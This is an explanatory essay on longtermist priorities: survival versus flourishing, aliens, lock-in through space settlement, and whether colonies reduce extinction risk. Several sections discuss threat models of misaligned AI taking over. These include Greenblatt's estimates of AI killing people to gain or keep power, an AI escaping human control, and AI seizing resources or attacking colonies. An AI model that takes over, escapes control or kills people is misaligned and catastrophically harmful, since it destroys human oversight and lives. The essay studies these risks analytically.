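In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) adds both kinds of replacement to the model in which the value of the future is the chance of survival (S) times flourishing (F). A new species on Earth raises S, because it might build a civilisation after a pandemic killed every human. This has little effect on the comparison between survival and flourishing if most of the risk comes from AI. For example, if S is 80% and F is 10%, the problem of flourishing is 36 times as large as the problem of survival. If pandemics account for two of the 20 percentage points of risk, and another species would rebuild half the time, S rises to 81% and the ratio rises to 38. But for a donor who funds only pandemic prevention, the same chance of rebuilding halves the long-term benefit.

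Aliens lower F, because F measures the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. Let f be the expected value of our future if there are no aliens, f* the value of a best feasible future, and A the fraction of our resources that aliens would use if we were absent. MacAskill assumes that we and they would split these resources evenly, would use them equally well, and that twice the resources produce twice the value. Our presence then costs the aliens resources worth fA/2, and:

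F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

If f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is 0.5, the aliens lose 0.025. F is then 0.075 / 0.975, or about 0.077, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

The published formula subtracts what the aliens lose by sharing with us but omits what we lose by sharing with them. If humanity gets only three-quarters of the resources, its expected future is worth 0.075 and its best feasible future 0.75. Subtracting the aliens' loss of 0.025 from each gives 0.05 and 0.725, so F is about 0.069 and the ratio is 54. This version also fits MacAskill's other estimate better, because it halves the value of having humans around, as a 50% chance of equally good aliens should. The published formula reduces that value by only a quarter. Under either formula, the possibility of aliens weakens the case for survival more than the case for flourishing.

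### The existence neutrality hypothesis

Riché, whose series on this subject opens with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, takes the argument further. His existence neutrality hypothesis is that little value would be lost if humanity never settled space, because other civilisations would take most of the resources we would have used and would, on average, do about as much good with them.

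Riché's best guess is that civilizations elsewhere would recover 84% of the resources humans would have used, and his conservative estimate is 64%. If the best guess is right, preventing extinction is worth 16% as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe. That falls to about 8% if another species on Earth also had a 50% chance of rebuilding civilization.

These figures depend on a disputed theory of choice. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of you, who will make the same choices you do. Under evidential decision theory, you count their choices along with your own, so universes where civilisations are common get more weight because they contain more copies. Under causal decision theory, you count only what your own choice causes. The stakes are then highest where humanity is alone, since no one else would use what we left, so those universes get more weight. Riché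 accepts that the hypothesis is mostly wrong under causal decision theory, with other civilisations recovering at most half of our resources and possibly less than 1%.

The main argument for valuing human and alien civilisations equally is that nobody can say whose descendants would use a galaxy better. One reader objected that people today can influence what humans will do in space but not what aliens will do. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns how good each civilisation would be on average, not how much anyone could improve it. But someone choosing between projects should care about both, because successful work on flourishing would make survival more valuable. If such work doubled the value of a human future, an alien civilisation would be half as good by comparison, and with both of MacAskill's probabilities at 50%, extinction would destroy 62.5% of the future's value instead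 of 25%.

### If AI takes over

AI might take humanity's place. In the comments on Hutchinson's post in May 2026, MacAskill argued that AI would settle other stars in essentially every case where it disempowered humanity. This is the main reason he sees a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will keep Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He also assumes that new species would evolve to replace humans after a pandemic. If that happened only half the time, the risk of human extinction from causes other than AI would have to be under 2% for his estimate to hold.

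In Tremlett's symposium the year before, MacAskill had put the probability of a similar event at 1–5%. If only total extinction counts as a failure to survive and F is 10%, the problem of flourishing is 171 times as large as the problem of survival when the risk is 5%, and 891 times as large when it is 1%. Much of this increase comes from relabelling, because preventing an AI takeover now counts as work on flourishing.

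A forum user, Jari, asked whether the estimate of under 1% allowed for mirror life, synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Immune systems might not recognise these microbes, which could infect animals and plants as well as people. Jari added that the next 75 years might bring other technologies that make the world much easier to destroy. MacAskill answered other comments but not this one. Mirror life is a serious difficulty for his estimate because it could kill the species that were supposed to replace us before any AI could carry on alone. A 2% chance of such a disaster would double his upper limit, though flourishing would still be by far the larger problem if F is 10%.

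### How many people an AI takeover would kill

MacAskill also thought that most AI takeovers would leave some humans alive. He put the chance that humanity would survive beyond 2100 after one at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Present-day civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and a small surviving population would need much less. A few AI systems with a slight reason to spare people would therefore be enough to keep some alive. That reason might be some concern for humans, a promise made during the takeover, or the usefulness of people for experiments.

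Tristan Katz replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. Another user, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected a takeover to kill either less than 5% of people or more than 95%, and found figures in between, such as 35%, implausible.

Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed estimate, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of all people to die (4 billion today) and puts the chance that everyone dies within 300 years at about 25%. He calls the figures speculative and distinguishes three causes of death.

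| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| AI industry expands and destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| AI actively wants to kill people | 4% |
| Killing people helps AI to take or keep power | 5% |

In the 75% of cases where some people survive, Greenblatt expects about 35% of the population to die. This adds 26 percentage points to the 25% from extinction, for a total of about half.

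Industrial expansion is the largest danger because it could kill people even if AI were not hostile to them. AI might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight reason to keep them alive, and a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing each other. Together these estimates give a chance of about 70% that AI would have such a reason and that it would be enough.

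One reader accepted this reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. With 12% instead of Greenblatt's 85%, AI would spare humanity for a slight reason only about 10% of the time. Another objection is that a billionth of 10 billion galaxies is ten galaxies, and an AI that valued each extra galaxy as much as the last would give up ten only if it cared about people a great deal. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* took a view closer to Greenblatt's and put the chance of billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%.

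For anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, the difference between these estimates is billions of lives. The difference matters much less for the very long-term future, because AI would control the stars whether or not it kept a few million humans alive. Greenblatt likewise thinks raising the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% should not change most people's priorities much. It matters more whether a civilisation run by AI would have any value, and whether it would keep out others that did. MacAskill thinks it plausible that AI would prevent aliens from settling our region.

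The table compares four disasters, assuming a 50% chance that another species would rebuild and, if none did, a 50% chance that aliens would come.

| Disaster | Possible replacements | Value lost if replacements are as good as humans | Value lost if they are half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills only humans | Another species or aliens | 25% | 62.5% |
| Mirror life kills all complex life | Aliens | 50% | 75% |
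| AI takes over and builds a civilisation of some worth | AI | 0% | 50% |
| AI takes over, creates nothing of value and keeps aliens out | None | 100% | 100% |

If replacements are as good as humans, a takeover by worthless AI is four times as bad for the long-term future as a pandemic that kills everyone, even if the AI spares most of the people now alive. Riché therefore suggests that, as a fallback, AI developers train early systems not to want to settle space. If one escaped human control, it might then leave the stars for others to settle.

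## Whether decisions about space would be permanent

A takeover by a worthless AI or a bad division of space among people would do so much damage to the long-term future only if nobody could ever reverse it. If later generations could redo the division after a million years, the mistake would spoil only a thousandth of a billion-year history, and extinction would look much more like the only permanent loss.

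### What counts as permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that a feature of the future locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Their examples include human extinction, and many independent groups sending settlers in different directions, after which nobody could ever again coordinate all the groups.

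In *The Precipice*, Ord defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is hard to say if some of the decision-makers are AI systems designed to dislike that change. They admit that their own definition has a drawback, since it counts as lock-in both a rash decision and the considered view of people who have reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

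In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence because no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of influence. To count as persistently path-dependent, an effect must be one that could easily not have happened if history had gone another way, must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and must predictably change the expected value of the distant future. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, that outcome could meet all three conditions even if the US government changed many times afterwards.

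Lasting long enough would be difficult. Suppose every settled star system has the same small chance, in any million years, of changing hands or values. For at least half to remain unchanged after a billion years, that chance must be below about 0.07%. If it is 1%, about 37% remain unchanged after 100 million years, but only about one in 23,000 after a billion. No human institution offers evidence of stability on this scale; the Aztec empire, for example, lasted about a century.

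### From a few launches to a settled universe

The argument that space would be different starts with self-copying machines. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that humanity could probably launch probes to the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and material. They imagined taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, which would take about 36 years. The finished collectors would then gather enough energy for the launch in roughly six hours, which gives the paper its title. As the forum post *Relativistic Colonization* explains, a single solar system would send one probe to each galaxy, where it would copy itself and send the copies to all the stars.

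The number of galaxies that probes could reach depends heavily on their speed, because space expands while they travel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate 116 million galaxies for probes launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Even the highest figure is less than half the 10 billion that MacAskill and Moorhouse count.

A probe might carry an AI system and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival. MacAskill thinks that a star system might then be much easier to defend than to conquer, a condition known as defence dominance. Owners could still sell systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend strongly on the first one. Nobody would need to plan for ownership to last, because an owner who never died, or who left everything to chosen heirs, would keep the territory by default.

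Settlement would also remove one of the few ways to escape an otherwise permanent regime. Finnveden and colleagues note that a government dominating Earth might have to stop unauthorised departures, because people who got away could build a rival civilisation. Once its own probes had claimed everything within reach, it could let anyone leave, because they would have nowhere left to settle.

### How distance and expansion limit correction

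Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so anyone who sent a question to settlers there would wait about 5 million years for the answer. The expansion of the universe makes any exchange with sufficiently distant galaxies impossible. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places our event horizon, the farthest distance that light leaving now could ever reach, at a redshift of about 1.8. Light reaching us today from a galaxy at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the horizon. We see them by light that left long ago, but no probe or message sent now could reach them.

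The same limit applies inside a civilisation that spreads far enough. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) divides such a civilisation's territory by whether each region can still signal the home galaxy. If we measure distances in a way that factors out the expansion of the universe, light leaving today can travel at most some distance R, and settlers moving at almost light speed can get almost as far. Their signals must then travel back, so only settlers who stop within R/2 can ever tell their home galaxy that they have arrived. To report home and receive an answer, they must stop within R/3.

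Settlers travelling at close to light speed can report home only from within half their maximum range, and can get an answer only within a third of it. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, those regions contain one-eighth and less than 4% of their territory. Settlers travelling at a fifth of light speed claim far less space, but they can report home from about 58% of it and get an answer in 36%. Gravity holds our own group of galaxies together against the expansion of the universe, so settlers within it could stay in touch indefinitely. The nearest large galaxy outside the group is about 6 million light years away.

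Despite this isolation, the founders could correct a mistake if they noticed it early and had built probes that obey later messages. MacAskill suggests that the probes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

Isolation could also protect whatever was already established. Finnveden and colleagues report a prediction that in about 150 billion years travellers will be able to reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled such a group of galaxies by then would never again face outside interference.

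### Whether later probes could overtake the first

In the May 2026 discussion of Hutchinson's post, Oscar D argued that the first missions to other galaxies would probably be a lock-in, so that if the people who sent them had bad values or a bad form of organisation, the future would probably be bad too. Hutchinson found this more plausible than many proposed lock-ins, but expected people to send probes early and overtake them later with better ones. She added that very rapid technological development might change this.

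A replacement probe travelling at speed v₂ will reach a destination at distance D before a slower probe travelling at v₁ if it leaves less than D × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) after the first. The table gives this interval, ignoring cosmic expansion.

| Destination | First probe at 50% of light speed, second at 99% | First at 99%, second at 99.9% | First at 99.99%, second at almost light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
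| Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years | 4.4 years | 15 days | 4 hours |
| A star 50,000 light years away | 49,000 years | 455 years | 5 years |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 23,000 years | 250 years |

Hutchinson's reply works well for distant galaxies if the first probes are slow, but badly for the nearest stars. It eventually fails everywhere because nothing can travel faster than light. If AI compresses centuries of engineering into a decade or two, people might overtake the slow early probes almost at once, but they would also soon launch probes that nobody could overtake. The mistake to worry about would then be one made with the first wave of probes to travel close to the speed of light.

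Overtaking the first probes also requires that someone with better values can still launch faster ones. If the regime that sent the first probes controls the solar system, it will probably send the faster ones too.

### Whether a territory would be easy to hold

Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found ways to defeat them. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if defence keeps its advantage until people have invented nearly everything they ever will.

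Jordan Stone, who studies how space activities relate to AI, gives several reasons to think defenders might have an advantage over attackers from other stars. An attacker 100 light years away sees the defenders as they were a century ago. The attacker's weapons take at least another century to arrive, and news of the result takes a century more, by which time surviving defenders may have rebuilt. Defenders can respond at once with the energy of their own star. They could also surround their system with debris, which would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. Stone guesses that an attacker would have to spend five times as much as the defender, and perhaps twenty times as much.

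A defender's advantage of five to one may not be enough to make decisions about space permanent. Help from an ally would take years to arrive, so an alliance of more than five equally strong star systems could overwhelm its neighbours one at a time. Each conquest would use up a great deal of resources, but the attackers would gain a star that shines for billions of years. To prevent this, defenders would need a much larger advantage or allies able to punish the attackers afterwards.

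Defenders would also be weak when they first arrived. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage during the decades before defenders have built many solar collectors, and doubts that the first arrivals would have more than a few years' lead. Later, the collectors could be vulnerable, since the most efficient ones may be too large and fragile to dodge a beam. Arriving first might therefore matter less than arriving with enough force to defend the territory.

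If attackers had the advantage, the first division of space would not last, but the final outcome might be permanent, because the strongest power could conquer the others one by one until it had no rivals.

### Whether values would drift

Even an owner who can never lose a territory might later use it differently. Governments have changed because their leaders died, their supporters turned against them, new inventions spread new ideas, or foreigners interfered. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of these causes. A government could train an AI system to understand and enforce its constitution, keep copies in many places, and reload the original whenever it suspected the working copies had changed. MacAskill adds that rulers could design their successors, and most of their subjects, to agree with them.

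Storing the values accurately is the easier part. Suppose each copy of a piece of digital information has a 1% chance of corruption, and the system uses the version that most copies share. The chance of error is then about one in 3,400 with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine. These odds require the errors to be independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that no single accident can damage most of them.

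An AI system's interpretation of its goals is harder to protect than the stored record of them, because the system has to learn about new situations, and learning may change what it takes its goals to mean. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running several unchanged copies of the original system, informing them in different ways and letting them discuss the right decision. An institution that still feared change could forbid the inquiries that threatened it, and in the extreme case stop all philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, though they say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

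Their argument allows for an important exception. If careful moral reflection leads almost everyone to the same conclusions, institutions that permit such reflection will end up alike, however different they were at first. The first settlers' values would then matter less, except where the settlers had forbidden that reflection.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that settlers in different galaxies could stay alike without talking to one another, which many people find hard to believe. If every expedition carries the same stable values, each can stay true to them on its own, and rules they all carry could resolve any differences if they meet again. This answers the worry about distance only if each expedition can keep its values from drifting.

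Ben Millwood, who argued that distance might protect institutions as well as people, still thought it reasonable to believe that only survival would become permanent. The two differ because spreading out does more for survival than for any particular set of values. Suppose founders settle 1,000 systems, and each has a 10% chance of lasting a billion years. Some will almost certainly last, and these can resettle the empty ones. If each instead has a 10% chance of keeping its founders' institutions, some will almost certainly keep them, but about 900 will not, and nobody can easily win those back if territory is hard to take. Even so, institutions that controlled a tenth of settled space for a billion years would have an enormous effect, so someone who could predictably improve the founders' institutions would have good reason to try.

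### Races for unclaimed stars

Competition on the frontier could also replace the founders' values. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of settlement in which each colony grows around a star and then launches "seeds" towards stars further out. Colonists who stop to enjoy what they have, or who launch too slowly, fall behind. Hanson wrote in a summary that only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed tend to stay near the leading edge, unless someone can enforce property rights over unclaimed systems. After enough generations, the frontier would belong to groups that care about little except expanding, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

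The race could also waste many of the resources the settlers were competing for. *The Great Filter*, another essay by Hanson, predicts that colonists may send ever faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys for a chance to be the first to claim vast empty territories. The launches would use up resources that could have supported good lives.

Selection of this kind needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, contrasts settlement in short hops with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If settlers cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years, they go through 10,000 generations of colonies, enough for a small difference in speed to matter. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, there are only two generations, because a probe goes directly from the solar system to each galaxy and its copies go directly to the stars. The paper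 adds that this plan is not the fastest possible, so competitors might depart from it.

The speed of light limits how much a faster probe can gain in the race. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, and the probe arrives less than 1% sooner. That could still be worth the energy, because it saves about 23,000 years on the way to Andromeda, but each further increase saves less time. Braking is a more serious problem, since a faster probe may need far more fuel to stop.

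Hanson (2008) also made the result conditional on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they compete without restraint, selection determines how settlers at the frontier behave, but it may not if they agree on rules and can enforce them before anyone leaves. Hanson's model is therefore a good argument against relying on the first settlers' intentions. It doesn't show that early decisions have no lasting effect, since the decision to let an unrestricted race begin could be one of the most permanent.

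A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, raised a related doubt. If several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values kept fighting, natural selection would continue among them, and the future would be no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth. This objection is strong if powers can conquer or outgrow one another. It is much weaker if all the territory has an owner and nobody can take it, because selection would then have little effect.

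### Whether the contest would end before anyone left

Stone doubts that a race to the stars will decide much. In Stone's model, people compete first for control of Earth, probably through AI or self-replicating machines, then for the Sun's energy, and finally for other stars. Stone guesses that about 70% of the long-term future depends on the contest for Earth, 30% on the contest for the Sun, and almost none on the race to other stars.

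The Sun matters because solar collectors can power the factories that make more collectors. By Stone's figures, the area of collectors grows about 80-fold in the first four years. If one company started with $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Collecting 0.1% of the Sun's output would supply about 2 million times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Someone with that much energy could launch probes to thousands of stars and prevent anyone else from doing so.

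A group that headed straight for Alpha Centauri would be at a disadvantage, because its probe would need years or decades to arrive and would then have to build an industry from nothing. If a laser in the solar system pushed or slowed the probe, whoever controlled the Sun's energy might block the beam. Energy alone would not stop such a group from leaving, since a one-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed carries only about a thousandth of the energy people use in a year. The harder problem is building something so small that can stop, mine and copy itself.

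Critics of Stone's model give Earth even more weight than Stone does. One argued that Earth's economy could still grow so much that a leading power would become unbeatable without going to space. Another thought that nobody would get the four-year lead, because every country with self-replicating industry would start expanding immediately for fear that a year's delay could be fatal. Stone accepts that the contest for the Sun may not matter very much, and would fear a superintelligent AI on Earth more than Earth's economy. But Stone thinks some early advantages in space, such as access to asteroids, fuel depots, the Moon's poles and launch sites, would survive the arrival of advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise includes races for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that will be hard to reverse.

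In Stone's model, the permanent decisions are closer. Most would concern who controls the most powerful AI, who may mine asteroids and who can reach orbit, so they would not look like decisions about distant stars.

An early lead would still have to last. MacAskill calls one way this might happen "lock-in escape velocity". A government secure for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. Going from ten years to a billion would take about 27 doublings. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the government would get through all of them about three-quarters of the time, but at 90% per step it would do so only about 6% of the time. Most of the risk should come in the early steps, because the government would later have better technology and fewer rivals.

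### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. A one-in-three chance that events this century settle which value it has would lower the expected variance by a third. Events that are certain to happen but only shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in either direction, would lower it by the same amount.

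Extinction would account for little of this unless it is quite likely. Suppose a surviving future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and extinction is worth 0. If the risk of extinction is 1%, learning whether it will happen removes about 1% of the variance on average. If the risk is 20%, it removes a sixth, which is half of MacAskill's third.

His estimate starts from the likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. His 2025 essay cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks advanced AI will more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth, and Forethought's summary gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years. He then expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead. Its leaders would want to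 protect their power through a dangerous period and could live long enough to benefit from keeping it. History suggests that some would try to keep it. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

No calculation connects these judgements to the figure of a third. It could come from multiplying the 90% chance of AGI by a 60% chance that AGI causes explosive growth and a 62% chance that such growth settles the future completely. If the last figure were 20% instead, the fall in variance would be about 11%. The 62% also has the least evidence behind it of the three. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century, but in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* (2021) he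 called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues published one a year later, but it mainly concerns whether permanent institutions are possible and covers much less about whether people will build them.

A donor also can't act usefully on a fall in variance if nobody can tell which events would make the future better. MacAskill's third condition, a predictable effect on value, is therefore the hardest for decisions about space to meet. A donor could be certain that the first division of star systems would last a billion years and still not know which division to support.

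## Whether spreading through space makes civilisation safer

Many longtermists expect space settlement to protect civilisation, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. If they are right, delaying settlement to improve it also prolongs the danger of extinction. Other researchers think settlement would create new dangers, in which case a badly planned expansion might itself destroy civilisation. Whether settlement makes civilisation safer also affects the value of preventing extinction now.

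### If the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also brings the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − r)², the next three (1 − r)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

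v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. A civilisation that survives gets the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The project therefore gains:

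f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but leaves survivors with less time. Even removing the risk entirely gains only one century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

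Later centuries may be worth more than this one, especially if people settle space. Settlers who spread in all directions at a steady speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If value grew this way from now on, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 60 present centuries if the risk were 20% per century, and about 75 million if it were 0.2%. Growth therefore strengthens the case for prioritising survival, but far more when the risk is low. Thorstad warns that such growth may start late or never happen.

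A sudden jump in value would make more difference. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but energy from space makes every century from the third onward a million times as valuable as this one. The same 10% cut is then worth about as much as 64,000 centuries like this one, even though civilisation would last only four more centuries on average. People who expect AI to bring settlement within decades can therefore dispute part of Thorstad's conclusion. Without such rapid growth in value, preventing extinction has astronomical value only if the risk later falls.

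### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might invent the means to destroy themselves before learning to control them, and that civilisations that learned in time would be safe. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the corresponding claim about humanity, that extinction risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there.

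Let the dangerous period last N centuries, and let q be the risk per century afterwards. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first part can never exceed one century. The second is the extra chance of getting through the whole dangerous period, multiplied by the value of the safe future beyond it. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth, in present centuries, if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

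| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

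The risk would also have to fall very far. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years on Earth requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk this century.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people each of their governments cares about by at most 20. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled a world that spends more on safety as it gets richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology,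 whereas the model attributes them to consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

### Space as a refuge

Sagan thought every civilisation that wanted to survive would have to settle space. Thorstad agrees that this would help against natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, so removing all of it would reduce his estimate of the total risk by less than a thousandth. Most of that total comes from things people might do, particularly with AI and engineered diseases. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI could take over Earth but fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars, or that terrorists could infect everyone on Earth but be unable to get the disease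 to another planet.

Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) makes a more hopeful case for Mars, in reply to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who wants to preserve the planet for science and thinks a colony would protect people against very little. Stoner points out that colonists could fight wars on Mars too, and jokes that the dinosaurs died out for lack of blankets, not a space programme. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, and that the distance would also help against pandemics. He adds that humans would need more than blankets too, and might need bunkers with supplies for thousands of years. Mars could also be a stop on the way to somewhere safer, because settlers could turn its ice into rocket fuel.

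A colony can replace Earth's population only if it no longer needs Earth. Colonists on Mars would depend on machines for air, and nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in such low gravity. Gottlieb suggests building rotating stations in orbit where they could do so. Because a few angry people could destroy the air supply, a colony might have to restrict freedom to survive, perhaps so much that it would not be worth founding. Making Mars habitable might take tens of thousands of years, far too long to end a time of perils within two centuries.

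Gottlieb leaves open whether Mars is the best investment in survival. He says a full argument would have to compare its costs and benefits with those of other measures, such as reducing nuclear arsenals. A commenter on Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* pointed out that a colony partly dependent on Earth might still have some value. It would only have to outlast a pandemic or nuclear winter and then send people back.

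Rendall argues that Thorstad gives too little weight to what happens when there are many settlements. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and want nothing more to do with it. Others would isolate themselves because they feared extinction. An AI that spread by radio could not infect a colony that refused to listen, and colonies might use AI systems of their own to block messages. Even if most settlements failed, humanity would still have a long future if a few survived.

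A commenter replied that an AI would not need anyone to listen. Sending a machine to kill colonists is much easier than sending the colonists, and today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an attacker would need strange motives to pursue a few hermits. But an AI trying to acquire every available resource for its computers would have the same reason to take Pluto as Earth.

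The value of space settlements as refuges depends on how many dangers they share. Suppose ten settlements each have an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century. The chance that all ten are destroyed in that century is about one in 10 million. If there is also a 1% chance of an AI that destroys all of them, the risk of losing all ten is about 1%, and by Thorstad's calculation a 10% cut in today's risk is worth at most 1.6 centuries. Ord similarly argues in *The Precipice* that war and disease are only somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another, but a hostile AI would probably affect them all.

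### Whether colonies would fear one another

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks settling space could make extinction more likely. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres argued that people on different worlds would gradually become different species, through natural selection and especially through redesigning their own bodies and minds. They would also develop different languages, religions and governments. In time they might be unable to read one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

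Mistrust could then lead to war even if nobody wanted one. A colony that builds weapons to protect itself may appear to be preparing to attack, so its neighbour arms too, which seems to confirm the first colony's fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the 17th century that people escape such fear by submitting to a government strong enough to keep the peace, which he called a Leviathan.

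Torres doubts that any government could do this across space. If a colony 20 light years away called for help, Earth would receive the message 20 years later. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would then take 80 years to get there. Threats of retaliation might not deter attacks either, because a victim with a vast number of possible enemies could struggle to tell who had attacked. A colony might therefore decide to destroy its neighbours before they could attack.

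Torres concluded that people should delay settling space for as long as possible. The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) and thought it showed only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one was likely. He saw little reason for colonies to fight if they shared no resources and rarely communicated. Rendall likewise notes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war with each other. Danaher also warned that people who act on remote possibilities of disaster are the most likely to strike first.

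Ćirković, an astronomer, replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argued that aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings who design their own minds would probably leave it behind. This is a weak answer to the security dilemma, which can arise from mistrust alone. Ćirković accepted that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but thought Torres had to show that these causes would be powerful enough.

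Ćirković's argument about the practical side of war is better. He argues that an army crossing interstellar space to steal resources would face defenders who had enormous advantages and could destroy the resources before losing them, while billions of other stars would be undefended. Fanatics could spread their beliefs more easily by radio, just as modern preachers use television instead of crusades. Torres had also written of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculated that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release.

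Ćirković objected most strongly to the idea that diversity leads to war. People who redesign themselves could become just as different on Earth, where attacking one another would be much easier. Torres's argument would therefore also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, and Ćirković blamed history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Staying on Earth could also be dangerous because, if aliens exist and are as warlike as Torres expects colonies to be, a humanity confined to one planet would be an easy target.

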